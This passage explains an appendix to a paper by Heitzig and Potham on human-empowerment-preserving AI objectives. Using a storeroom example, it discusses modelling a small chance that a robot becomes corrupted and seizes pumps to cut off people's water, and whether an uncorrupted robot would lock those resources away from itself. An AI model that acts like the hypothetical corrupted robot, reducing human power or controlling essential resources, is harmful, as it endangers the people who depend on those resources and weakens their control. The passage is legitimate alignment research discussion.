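An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a way to make the robot allow for this. The designer adds to the robot's world model a small chance, at every step, that the robot becomes permanently corrupted and starts to reduce human power. Heitzig and Potham have not reported a test of this idea. In the storeroom, it could break the tie between taking a pump and waiting, because a corrupted robot that already had the pump could cut off the water sooner. If the chance of corruption was small, the difference would be small too, and a robot that chose softly might ignore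 it. A corrupted robot could also take the pumps later, so an uncorrupted robot would do more good by locking them away from itself than by leaving them where they were.
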